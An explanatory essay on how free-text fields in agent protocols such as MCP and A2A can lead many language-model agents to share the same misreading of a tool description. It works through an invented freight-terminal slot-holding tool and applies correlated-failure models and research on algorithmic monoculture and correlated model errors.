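# Free-text fields in agent protocols and how language models misread them together

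## The text fields in agent protocols and how models read them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) chooses the next step of a task and ordinary software carries it out. The model can only write text, so to look up a price or book a truck into a freight terminal, it writes a *tool call*, a short structured message that names a function and gives the values it needs. The software around the model, called the *harness*, assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls, and returns the results to it. This cycle repeats until the task ends or someone stops it.

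A *protocol* is an agreed format for these messages. It lets an agent use tools or other agents from companies its developer has never dealt with. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects agents to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. Agent Skills is a format for packages of written instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them.

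All of these formats combine a schema with ordinary language. A *schema* is a machine-readable statement of which fields a message has and which types and values they may take. Software can check a message against it without understanding the subject. A *free-text field* is a part of a protocol message written in ordinary language. Software can check its form but not its meaning, which in these systems is usually interpreted by a language model. If one model misreads a field, the mistake affects only its owner. A different kind of problem arises when the agents of many owners misread the same sentence in the same way, and ordinary software checks do not detect it.

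Protocols let many models misread the same text because they replace custom connectors with a common format. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) explains that three AI applications and three tools need nine custom connectors without a common format, but only six connections with one. The programmer who wrote a custom connector read the manual and could ask the provider about anything unclear. Under a protocol, the provider writes one description, and every customer's model interprets it without a programmer's help.

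The idea of letting a model read the description is older than MCP. Early dialogue systems, the kind that book restaurants by chat, worked from a fixed list of services and needed new training data for each addition. In 2019 Google researchers released the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, more than 20,000 conversations across 20 domains, in which a single model had to handle unfamiliar services from their natural-language descriptions. Schlapbach maps that design onto MCP almost piece by piece: an "intent" corresponds to a tool, required "slots" to required parameters, and the description to the description. (Still older agent languages tried to give messages formal meanings instead.)

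### The fields, one by one

The table lists the main free-text fields in MCP and A2A, with the reader that the official definitions name for each.

| Protocol | Field | Required? | Reader named in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | tool name | yes | software |
| MCP | tool title | no | end users |
| MCP | tool description | no | humans, with a note that it can help the model |
| MCP | parameter description | no | none |
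| A2A | agent card description | yes | "users and other agents" |
| A2A | skill name | yes | humans |
| A2A | skill description | yes | none |
| A2A | skill tags | yes | none |
| A2A | skill examples | no | none |

MCP names its versions by date. The current version is 2026-07-28, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that a tool's name should be unique on its server and have between 1 and 128 characters, drawn from unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. Developers build these identifiers out of ordinary words, which the model reads. Because the description is optional, a valid tool may give the model little other prose.

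Software does not enforce parameter descriptions, though their place inside the schema makes it easy to assume that it does. In the specification's weather example, the parameter `location` has the type "string" and the description "City name or zip code". A check against the schema would accept "the place we talked about yesterday" as well as "New York". The example also returns a temperature, which the schema requires to be a number, but the unit, Celsius, appears only in the prose description.

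The specification defines a tool description as a "human-readable description of functionality". In the official Python types for the same version, Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, the definition also begins with "human-readable", then adds that clients can use the text as a kind of "hint" to improve the model's understanding. According to the documentation of the Model Context Protocol project's official C# kit, a model usually receives the text and uses it to determine whether a tool suits the user's request and how to call it. The description is therefore nominally written for a person, but the model's interpretation decides what happens. This matters because people writing for colleagues in the same trade leave out what everyone in the trade knows, and a colleague who is unsure can ask.

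A2A has more to convey, because it connects the caller to a whole agent. Version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), and still appears to be the working version, since the connector in MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) targeted 1.0.0 in November. An A2A agent publishes an *agent card*, a file at a fixed web address that lists who the agent is, how to reach it and what it can do. Ghumare stresses that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so the caller can't see its tools, memory, model or plan. The caller therefore has little besides the card to judge the agent by before handing over any work.

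The card must include a description, for which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* gives the sample text "Agent that helps users with recipes and cooking." The card also lists the agent's skills, each of which needs a name, a "detailed description" and a set of keyword tags. A skill may also include examples, which are sample prompts or situations it can handle. (A2A skills are unrelated to the Agent Skills format.) An agent that routes work reads these entries when deciding whether to send a job, which leads Ghumare to call the examples "closer to product copy than to documentation". That is probably sound advice for winning traffic, but it also gives providers a reason to write attractive examples rather than exact ones, and nothing in the field's definition gives them a reason to be exact.

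In Agent Skills, the model's reading becomes decisive earlier. A skill is a file of instructions with a short header containing a name and a summary. The harness first shows the model only the headers of its available skills, and loads the body of a skill when the model judges from the summary that it applies. For example, the header reproduced in Implexa's *mcp best practices*, a third-party listing, lists the topics that the skill covers and then continues "Use this skill whenever building MCP servers, designing MCP tools", followed by many more occasions. The text openly addresses a model, which is arguably better than the MCP arrangement. But if the model misreads the summary and wrongly concludes that a skill does not apply, the instructions never load and no error appears.

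MCP is moving in the same direction. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, includes work on "progressive discovery", in which clients learn about a server's tools as they need them instead of loading the full catalogue at the start. This makes sense because long catalogues use many tokens, but more decisions will probably depend on whatever short text the model sees first.

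### From a description to a tool call

The rest of the subject is easier to follow with one case in hand. The case is invented, and so is everything about it. A freight terminal lets trucking companies reserve loading slots through an MCP server. Forty competing carriers use it, each with its own agent. One of the terminal's tools has this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "hold_slot",
  "description": "Holds a loading slot until confirmed",
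  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "slot_id": { "type": "string" },
      "carrier_id": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["slot_id", "carrier_id"]
  }
}
```

The terminal is the *provider*, the party that publishes the tool and writes its description. The terminal means that a hold stands, and the carrier pays for it, until the carrier confirms or releases it. An agent could easily read `hold_slot` differently, because on ticket sites and in restaurants a hold is often free and lapses by itself if the customer does nothing. An agent that reads it this way will treat holds as free. It may hold four slots to be safe, use one, and forget the others, and the terminal will bill for all four.

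Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, divide the process of getting from description to answer into a few steps. The terminal's sentence goes through them as follows.

The carrier's harness sends the terminal's server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server may tailor the set of tools to a caller's permissions but must not vary it between connections. If the server marks the response as public, a shared gateway may store a single copy and serve it to everyone. The forty carriers have the same permissions, so in practice they receive the same sentence.

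The harness then places the name, the description and the schema in the model's *context*, the text the model has in front of it when it writes. The carrier's instruction goes there too, perhaps "Get truck 14 loaded on Thursday morning, and keep our options open." The *calling agent* is the agent that reads the description and decides whether and how to use the tool. Its model cannot consult the terminal's source code or price list unless somebody has put them in the context as well. It has to work out what the tool does from the six-word description, the two parameter names and whatever it learned about holds in training.

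The model interprets the text next, usually without leaving a separate trace, because it does not have to state what it takes "hold" to mean. It writes a call to `hold_slot` with a `slot_id` of "THU-0800" and a `carrier_id` of "C17", and that call looks the same under either reading. The surrounding plan depends on the reading, which affects whether the agent holds one slot or four and whether it sets itself a reminder to release the spare ones.

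A person may see the call before it goes out. The maintainers recommend that someone always be able to deny a tool call. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds in a case like this, because a dispatcher who sees "hold_slot, THU-0800, C17" on a screen has the same few words to go on as the model, and quite possibly the same understanding of what a hold is.

The harness sends the call as a `tools/call` request. The terminal's server runs it and returns a result such as "Slot THU-0800 held for C17", which the harness adds to the context. The message is true, but it is also what an agent with the wrong reading expected, so it reinforces the misunderstanding. The misunderstanding comes to light when the invoice arrives, outside the protocol.

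### What a schema check catches

Schemas are still useful. Mistakes of form are often easy to fix because the system detects them at once and returns an error that the model can act on. Suppose the model leaves out `carrier_id`, or supplies the number 17 where the schema requires a string. MCP servers must validate their inputs, so the server refuses the call. The maintainers also recommend that the harness show validation errors to the model, which can then correct the call and retry. In their example, a model searches for flights with a departure date in the past, and the error text includes both the requirement that the date be in the future and the current date.

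The server accepts a call based on a misreading because both fields are present, both are strings, the slot exists and the carrier has an account. It cannot detect that the caller misread the hold as free.

Hasan and colleagues describe a more realistic scenario, built around an existing server for Yahoo Finance data. It is a motivating example, not a measured experiment, though they present it as a common failure in real deployments. The tool `get_historical_stock_prices` accepts a `period`, with permitted values from one day up to the maximum. Its description also includes the option to "use start and end" instead, but doesn't define either as a parameter or give a date format. Users ask what happened around last March. Because the description doesn't explain how to request specific dates, the model uses `period`, picks a range wide enough to contain March, and fetches several years of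 prices. These calls are all valid, so the engineers notice the problem only because responses slow down and costs rise. A modified version of the server replaces the vague phrase with explicit `start_date` and `end_date` parameters in a stated format, and the model then requests just the dates it needs.

Hasan and colleagues call the original a specification problem and "not a model bug", which seems right for that tool. They treat a tool description as both a specification of what the tool does and an instruction that steers the model. When the description has a gap, a programmer may stop and ask, but a model will often carry on with something plausible.

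### Ambiguity, omission and falsehood

Descriptions go wrong in different ways, which are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. Here a *misreading* is any reading that leads the calling agent to expect or do something the provider did not mean, even if the description is the sole cause.

A text is ambiguous when its words allow several readings. In "Holds a loading slot until confirmed", the last word has no subject. The carrier may have to confirm that its truck is coming, or the terminal may have to confirm that the slot is available. If the terminal confirms, a sensible agent would place the hold and wait, but the other reading calls for the opposite behaviour. A model usually favours one reading of an ambiguous text, and the one it gives most often is its *default reading*.

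Omission means that a needed fact is absent. The description does not mention money, release, or what happens to a hold that nobody confirms. A strong model may notice that the price is missing, which is valuable, but it cannot extract a price that the text does not contain. The most tempting mistake about `hold_slot`, assuming that a hold is free and lapses, owes more to omission than to ambiguity. Taken literally, "until confirmed" even favours the terminal, since it implies a hold with no other end. The assumption comes from outside the text and fills in what the terminal left out.

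The Model Context Protocol maintainers address part of this problem in their guidance on tools that create something lasting on a server, such as a shopping basket. They advise that the description state how long it lasts, "so the model can see it when deciding to create state", and give the example "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity". A terminal that followed this advice would have had to state that its holds on loading slots do not expire. But the guidance is explicitly non-binding, so a server can ignore it and still conform to the protocol, and it covers duration but not price. Gaps like the terminal's are not rare. Hasan and colleagues found at least one defect in 97.1% of the 856 descriptions they examined.

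Falsehood means that the text does not match the tool. For example, the terminal might have offered free two-hour holds, described them accurately, and later changed the billing without updating the description. All forty agents would then understand the description perfectly and still be wrong about the bill. Neither better reading nor clearer prose would prevent this error, so somebody has to compare the description with what the tool does.

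### When a misreading is shared

Suppose that each of the forty agents misreads about one description in ten, and that their errors are independent. We would expect about four agents to misread `hold_slot`, possibly in different ways. The chance that twenty or more would misread it is about two in ten billion. So if thirty agents treat holds as free, chance is not a plausible explanation. This is a *shared misreading*, in which many agents make the same mistake more often than independent errors would produce.

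Agents with competing owners may still read a description the same way. Many may run on the same model, or on models from one *model family*, meaning models from a single developer that share a base model, training data or a training method. Even models from rival developers may share a *training convention*, a habit of naming, format or interpretation that models of several families learn from similar data or training. For example, if most training text containing the word "hold" is about theatre seats and restaurant tables, models from several families could learn that a hold is free and lapses by itself. Before release, the terminal could test whether models read `hold_slot` this way by showing the description to several of them and asking each what an unconfirmed hold costs.

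## When the same mistake by many agents matters more than scattered mistakes

A provider with thirty tools publishes well over a hundred free-text fields, counting names and parameter descriptions, and nobody will test and rewrite them all with equal care. Choosing which to fix depends on how the errors are distributed as well as how often agents misread each text, though frequency is a decent place to start. Suppose forty carriers' agents use ten of the terminal's tools and misread a tenth of what they read. Four carriers may be confused about each tool, or all forty may be confused about one tool and none about the other nine. The average error rate is the same, but the second case could bring the loading yard to a halt.

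### Errors that coincide without contact

Forty agents with competing owners can make correlated errors even if they never exchange a message. The same problem arises in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The vote removes nearly all the errors if the programs fail independently, as software engineers once hoped they would. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why they usually don't, assuming only that some inputs are harder than others.

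It carries over directly from programs and inputs to agents and descriptions. Let t(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen agent misreads the text x, and let p be the average of t over all texts. Pick two agents separately and give both the same text. For that text their errors are independent, so both misread it with probability t(x)². Averaging over texts gives

P(both misread) = average of t² = p² + Var(t)

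where Var(t), the variance of t, measures how much the texts differ in how misleading they are. Independent errors would give p² alone. The extra term disappears only if every text is equally misleading, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Their illustration uses two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. The difference arises because the coins share the condition, even though neither affects the other.

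Dividing the extra term by its largest possible value gives the error correlation:

r = Var(t) / (p(1 − p))

It is 0 if all texts are equally misleading and 1 if every text misleads either everybody or nobody.

Errors can be rare and still be correlated. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average program fails on only 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Getting the majority vote to fail less than once in a billion inputs takes seventeen programs, but would take only five if the programs failed independently. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes a test of 27 real programs on a million inputs, which led Knight and Leveson to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated, so agents might also misread the same sentence for different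 reasons.

The model counts any two failures on the same input as a simultaneous failure, even if the wrong outputs differ. Only one misreading matters to the terminal, that holds are free and lapse by themselves, so t should be the chance of that misreading. The model also assumes that the agents are independent draws from a population. If thirty of the forty carriers bought their agents from one supplier, the real correlation is probably higher than the formula gives. It can also be lower. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to programs that teams build by deliberately different methods, and finds that this makes simultaneous failure less likely.

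### Forty carriers and one loading yard

With n agents, the expected number of misreadings is np, which for forty carriers and p = 0.1 is 4. The correlation has no effect on this number. It does affect the variance, which is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The part before the bracket is the variance if errors were independent, and the bracket accounts for each agent's tendency to err along with the n − 1 others. For the forty carriers, the variance is 3.6 × (1 + 39r), so the standard deviation, the typical distance from the expected 4, is 1.9 at r = 0 and 8.6 at r = 0.5.

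Suppose the yard jams once 12 carriers hold slots by mistake. The table compares three sets of descriptions, all with an average misreading rate of 10%.

| How the descriptions mislead | r | Two given agents both misread | Standard deviation among 40 | At least 12 misread | At least 1 misreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each misleads 10% of agents | 0 | 1% | 1.9 | 0.04% | 98.5% |
| 2 in 11 mislead 55% of agents, the rest nobody | 0.5 | 5.5% | 8.6 | 18% | 18% |
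| 1 in 10 misleads everybody, the rest nobody | 1 | 10% | 12 | 10% | 10% |

A jam is more than 250 times as likely when all the errors coincide as when they are independent. Jams are even more likely in the middle row, because a description that misleads all forty carriers uses more errors than a jam requires.

Jams are most frequent when just over 12 carriers misread each misleading description. Even then, the chance of a jam can't exceed one in three, because a jam takes at least 12 misreadings and the average is 4. So r alone does not determine how often the yard jams. For a similar reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together, and they worked with the whole distribution of t. A provider would probably gain more from looking for individual texts with a high t than from estimating r.

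The percentages apply when the provider knows nothing yet about the particular text. But the `hold_slot` description has its own misreading rate, t. If t is 0.8, about 32 carriers will misread the description this week, and about as many will misread it next week.

More carriers would not help much either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives the same variance formula for the average agent instead of the total. One term shrinks as agents join, but the other, the correlation times the variance of a single agent, stays the same. At p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the share of carriers that misread a text has a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, whether the terminal serves forty carriers or four thousand.

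### When damage grows faster than the number of mistakes

If every misreading costs a carrier $50 and has no other effect, the expected cost for forty carriers is $200 whatever the correlation r. Correlation changes the expected damage only when damage is not proportional to the number of mistakes.

The clearest case is a shared resource with a threshold. The first few mistaken holds at the terminal take slots that nobody wanted. Later holds take slots from trucks that need them, and eventually the queue blocks the access road, even for trucks with valid bookings.

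Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated something close to this. Fifty agents running on commercial models each represented a company with goods to ship and chose daily among twenty trucking firms. On the first day, up to 76% of the requests went to the same firm, which had room for only a small fraction of them. No agent had misread anything, and the firm was a sensible choice for each shipper alone. The crowding eased because the firm's price rose and the agents reacted. Showing them each firm's remaining capacity cut the concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus. I expect less self-correction at the terminal, since an agent that believes holds are free sees no price until the invoice.

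A shared misreading is worse when the agents' actions can't be reversed, because a warning then comes too late to help. When errors are scattered over time and across carriers, the first wrong invoice leads to a complaint, and the terminal can warn the other carriers. When all forty agents misread the text on the day it appears, they have all acted before the first complaint arrives. That may not matter much if the carriers can still release the holds, but it matters a great deal if the terminal has already turned trucks away and their cargo has missed its ship.

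Having a second agent check the first is less useful when both tend to misread the same text. Suppose a carrier has a second agent review the first one's plan, and each agent misreads the text in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both misread it in only 1% of cases, so the review would catch most misreadings. At r = 1, both misread it in 10% of cases, and the review catches nothing. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that correlated failure most easily produces agreement between parties, which overseers take as a sign of reliability. Measurements are needed to find out how often a second model catches a misreading in practice.

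A shared misreading can also weaken the terminal's position in a dispute. If four of the forty carriers refuse to pay for unused holds, the terminal can point to the thirty-six that understood the terms. But if all forty refuse, each can cite the other thirty-nine as evidence of what the sentence means. The terminal could then lose the dispute and go unpaid, because a word arguably means what nearly every competent reader takes it to mean, whatever the terminal intended.

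### What a shared reading is good for

A shared misreading is easier to find. Thirty complaints about the same line of an invoice lead the terminal to `hold_slot`, but when four carriers each misunderstand the field differently, their mistakes look like carelessness. A shared misreading is also easier to fix, since one edit may correct every agent at once.

Correlation lowers the risk when a single error is enough to do the damage, for example if one wrongly declared chemical tank could close the terminal. The last column of the table shows that the chance of at least one of the forty carriers misreading a text is 98.5% if their errors are independent and 10% if they all err together.

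Agents also need a common understanding to work together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, includes a small driving experiment. The experimenters trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, the convention they used for India. Pairs of untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40, although either rule would have worked if both cars had followed it. The models are old and the conflict was built in, but the mechanism is general.

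Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested both the benefit and the harm of similar answers in one experiment. They put twelve open requests, such as naming any city in the world, to 16 models and 301 people. When the instructions rewarded matching answers, two copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, against 31% for two people. When the instructions rewarded different answers, the copies still matched 27% of the time, against 4% for people. The terminal's carriers need agents that can both match and differ, since the agents should agree on what a hold is but spread their holds across different slots.

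Whether agreement helps therefore depends on what the agents agree on. In a simulated stock market, Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models, and prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of models rose. The researchers then gave every model the same misleading commentary, which understated the true value by 25–30%. When models made up the whole market, the pricing error grew to between five and seven times the baseline. Like the commentary, a description goes to every agent, so there would be little reason to make agents read it differently if their shared reading is correct.

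### How far the monoculture arguments apply

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the usual name for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The best-known result is in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, taking turns in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a common algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the next name on the list instead of a fresh evaluation of the remaining candidates. The paper proves that, under two conditions on the rankings, there is always some better-than-human algorithm that each firm does best to use, even though both would be better off if neither did.

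I think this result only partly applies to descriptions. Each carrier still does best to buy the model that reads most accurately, so the carriers may converge on one model without anybody planning it. But the loss mostly doesn't carry over, because it comes from competition for a limited pool, and one carrier understanding `hold_slot` correctly doesn't stop the others from understanding it too. The result becomes relevant again when the agents start choosing, for example if they all want the 8 a.m. slot.

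*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; this is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon, who wrote the earlier paper) studies a more general version of the hiring model. It proves that when every firm does what is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable, provided that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without any such restriction, the loss has no limit. I would not rely much on the bound here, because a description with a wrong default reading is like the excluded case, in that the typical agent is more likely to be wrong than right.

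Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study people whom every system fails, such as an applicant rejected by every employer. They divide the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. In an agent protocol, the provider is in the applicant's position when every caller misreads its description. For two agents reading one description, the ratio is 1 + Var(t)/p², or 5.5 at p = 0.1 and r = 0.5.

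The experiments by Bommasani and colleagues only partly support the worry. Systems trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than systems trained on separate samples. Their error rates were nearly identical, so accuracy figures wouldn't have shown the difference. Sharing a base model gave mixed results. In the image tests, systems trained from scratch failed more uniformly than systems built on a common model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. These were small classifiers, not agents, so I'd use the ratio but be wary of applying the results to agents.

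Hammond and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem with descriptions. They argue that the cost of building leading models keeps their number small, so many agents will run on a few similar models and share their failure modes, and that overlapping training data makes this worse. Their argument is about risk in general and includes no measured case of agents misreading a tool. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) later reported that Anthropic's study of multi-agent systems found that agents sharing a model tend to make similar choices, so a bad choice by one is likely to turn up in many others. Among the remedies Hammond and colleagues suggest, monitoring for correlated behaviour seems especially practical for a provider like the terminal, which already sees every carrier's calls.

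### Which fields to test first

Before any testing, the terminal's operators don't know how misleading its texts are, but they know what each tool can do. So they can sort the fields by what happens as more callers misread them.

If a carrier misreads the description of a tool that returns the gates' opening hours, it sends a truck at the wrong time and loses an hour. Forty such carriers lose forty hours. The ordinary method of multiplying the misreading rate by the loss from each misreading and the number of callers works here, and most such texts will probably rank low on the list.

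`hold_slot` belongs near the top because it draws on a shared resource with a threshold, and people discover the misreading only when the invoice arrives. The terminal should test it on several models even if complaints have been rare, since a text that caused no trouble with last year's agents may have a high t among this year's.

A parameter description that tells agents how to declare dangerous cargo needs different treatment, because one error is enough to cause harm. Testing can find a bad wording, but even a good one may not be safe enough. If each of forty agents independently misreads the text 1% of the time, the chance that at least one misreads it is about one in three.

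## Why different agents settle on the same wrong reading

Eckhardt and Lee's model takes each description's misreading rate as given, so it can't explain why one description misleads 80% of agents and another almost none. The table lists four possible causes. A provider can often tell which one applies by changing one thing, such as the model or a single word, and checking whether agents still misread the description.

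| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| The wording favours the wrong reading for almost any reader | People who don't know the tool make the same mistake as the models |
| The agents share a model family | The mistake is common in one family and rare in the others |
| Several families share a training convention | Models from rival developers make the mistake but comparable people don't, and it fades when a less familiar word replaces the usual one |
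| The agents receive the same copied wording or the same order of presentation | The same models read the description differently when they get another copy of the surrounding text, or the same text in another order |

None of the studies reviewed here directly measures shared misreading of protocol descriptions. To do so, a study would need to give the same descriptions to agents built on many models and record how each agent interpreted them and whether it was wrong. The evidence comes instead from related tasks: translation, exam questions, tool names and logic puzzles. It makes each cause plausible but gives little indication of how often any of them affects a tool description.

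### Wording that misleads almost any reader

Grammar may allow two readings of a sentence while everyday usage strongly favours one. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, built a collection of 5,712 short Chinese texts, 2,414 of them ambiguous. To see which reading a model adopts without asking it directly, they had models from Alibaba's Qwen series translate texts from the collection into English, 50 times each, and grouped the translations by meaning.

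One sentence, made up of the words for "protect", "is" and "the weak", can mean either that something protects the weak or that the weak do the protecting. The researchers list results for four models, each before and after it was trained to follow instructions. All eight versions chose the first reading in at least 92% of their translations, and none ever chose the second. They disagreed on a sentence with the same structure about helping an old man. After that training, three of the four models mostly made the old man the helper, and the fourth always had him receiving the help.

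Mo and colleagues attribute the contrast to usage, since people talk about protecting the weak far more often than about the weak protecting others. A Chinese speaker would probably tend toward the same reading. When people and models share a tendency like this, a provider gains little from its customers switching models and has to reword the sentence.

Models are also bad at noticing that a second reading exists. When twelve Qwen and Gemma models were asked for a one-word verdict on whether each text was ambiguous, their accuracy ranged from 43% to 63%. Always answering "no" would have scored 58%, and only two models beat that. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the answers more balanced, though often less accurate overall. In some of its written reasoning, Qwen3-32B listed both readings, dismissed one as less natural, and concluded that the text was unambiguous. An agent that did this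 with `hold_slot` would consider the terminal's meaning and then discard it.

### A shared model family

Forty carriers whose agents all run on one model are the extreme case of a shared model family. If each copy chose between two readings by a coin toss, about twenty carriers would end up with the wrong one, and a carrier that asked its agent several times would probably see both answers. *Instruction tuning*, the training stage mentioned above, makes such splits less common.

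One Chinese phrase can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". Before tuning, Qwen2.5-7B chose the first reading in 40% of its translations and the second in 42%. After tuning, it chose the first every time. Across the ambiguous texts, the spread of meanings, which Mo and colleagues measure as entropy, fell by 69% to 77% in the five models they tested both before and after tuning. Part of the lost variation was ordinary noise, because the spread fell about as much on unambiguous texts. Still, a tuned model that misreads a description is likely to misread it every time, and so is every copy of it that other carriers run.

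A model may settle on a reading that the rest of its family doesn't share. After tuning, the two smaller models always wrote about a protective cat, and the two larger ones always wrote about protecting the cat. A provider that sorted its test results only by developer would see an even split and miss that the reading depends on model size. The translation test covered only Qwen models, so it can't show whether tuning pushes different model families towards the same reading.

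Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models from many more developers. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, where random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, and 42% on Hugging Face, where random picks would match 13% of the time.

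They then used a regression to estimate how much several features of a pair of models add to this agreement. The last row of the table combines the regression's separate terms for each model's accuracy.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not estimated |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

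On Helm, high accuracy mattered far more than a shared developer in whether models made the same errors. A carrier that replaces a weak model with a strong one from another company should expect fewer errors, but those that remain are more likely to be ones that other carriers' agents also make.

These figures probably overstate how much the models themselves have in common. The comparison with random picks assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, but some would tempt any reader, as in the first cause. Mistakes in the answer key might also inflate the figures, since accurate models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

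Models from different companies may still be related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the models. A provider that sees agreement this close should probably count the two models as one family.

Related models also grade each other unreliably. When the researchers used one model's answers as the key for marking others, shared errors counted as correct. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one supplying the key, particularly those from the same company. A terminal that used one model to grade another's understanding of `hold_slot` could have the same problem.

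### Conventions that several families learn

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies an error that reveals conventions learned in training. Small models often call a tool by a plausible name that isn't in the list they were given. The paper traces these invented names to habits from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and proposes renaming the tool instead of changing the model.

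The PA-Tool method gives the model a tool's description without its name and asks it 32 times to propose one. It then chooses the proposal that is spelled nearly the same as the most others, on the theory that a model most often repeats names that were common in its training data. It renames parameters the same way. Software translates between the new names and the originals, so the tool doesn't have to change.

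On MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 tools, renaming cut Llama 3.1 8B's calls to non-existent tools by 80%. On τ-Bench, where an agent has to complete a customer's request over a longer conversation, the same model's naming errors fell by only about 15%, from 115 to 98.

There is some evidence that model families share these habits. Tool names fitted to a Qwen model also helped Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 8.1 percentage points in a test of choosing between similar tools. Lee and colleagues suggest that similar training text gave the two families partly overlapping conventions. But the new names may also just be clearer. Three people with software experience found them easier to understand than the originals in about half of their comparisons, and preferred the originals in only a tenth.

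An invented tool name is less dangerous than a misread description, because the server rejects the call at once. Renaming tools could even make misreadings more common, since a familiar name helps a model use a tool that works in the usual way but misleads it when the tool works differently. `hold_slot` may already be too familiar a name for a tool that charges for every unconfirmed hold. PA-Tool leaves descriptions unchanged, so it wouldn't add the missing price either.

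Researchers disagree about how similar different models' answers are in general. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers to each request from each model, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical.

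*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this number needs a better comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Pairs of answers that met one request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Some excess similarity remained, since pairs of answers to one request in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas did.

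Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether models are unusually uniform, because nobody in this dispute has a sound set of human answers to compare them with. In their own sample, 80% of the models' metaphors for time included a river, but this is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may simply have learned it from people. (They tried to collect human answers in a small pilot and set them aside, suspecting that language models had written most of them.)

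The same objection applies to testing descriptions. "The hold is free" and "the hold is billed" share a topic and most of their words, so a provider that compared agents' paraphrases this way could mistake opposite readings for agreement. The provider would also need answers from people to tell whether a misreading comes from a convention the agents learned in training or from wording that misleads everyone.

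In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) avoid having to score similarity by using puzzles whose valid solutions are all known. They tested six open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) from four developers. In 72 symbolic puzzles, the model had to match five items to five values under rules such as "E1 is not in V2". Each of these puzzles had two, four or six valid solutions. The other 48 were logic puzzles in everyday language, from which they had removed clues until each had two to four solutions. The prompt told the model that any valid solution would do. They analysed 32 requests per problem and called the most frequent valid solution the model's default.

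Every model favored its default solution. On the symbolic puzzles, the default's share of valid answers was 21 to 47 percentage points higher than if the model had chosen evenly among the solutions. Different models also tended to have the same default. Across the 15 pairs of models, the two models shared a default on 63% to 91% of the symbolic puzzles and 66% to 95% of the logic puzzles. If one model in each pair had chosen evenly among the valid solutions, the pair would have matched on about 30% of the symbolic puzzles and 39% of the logic puzzles.

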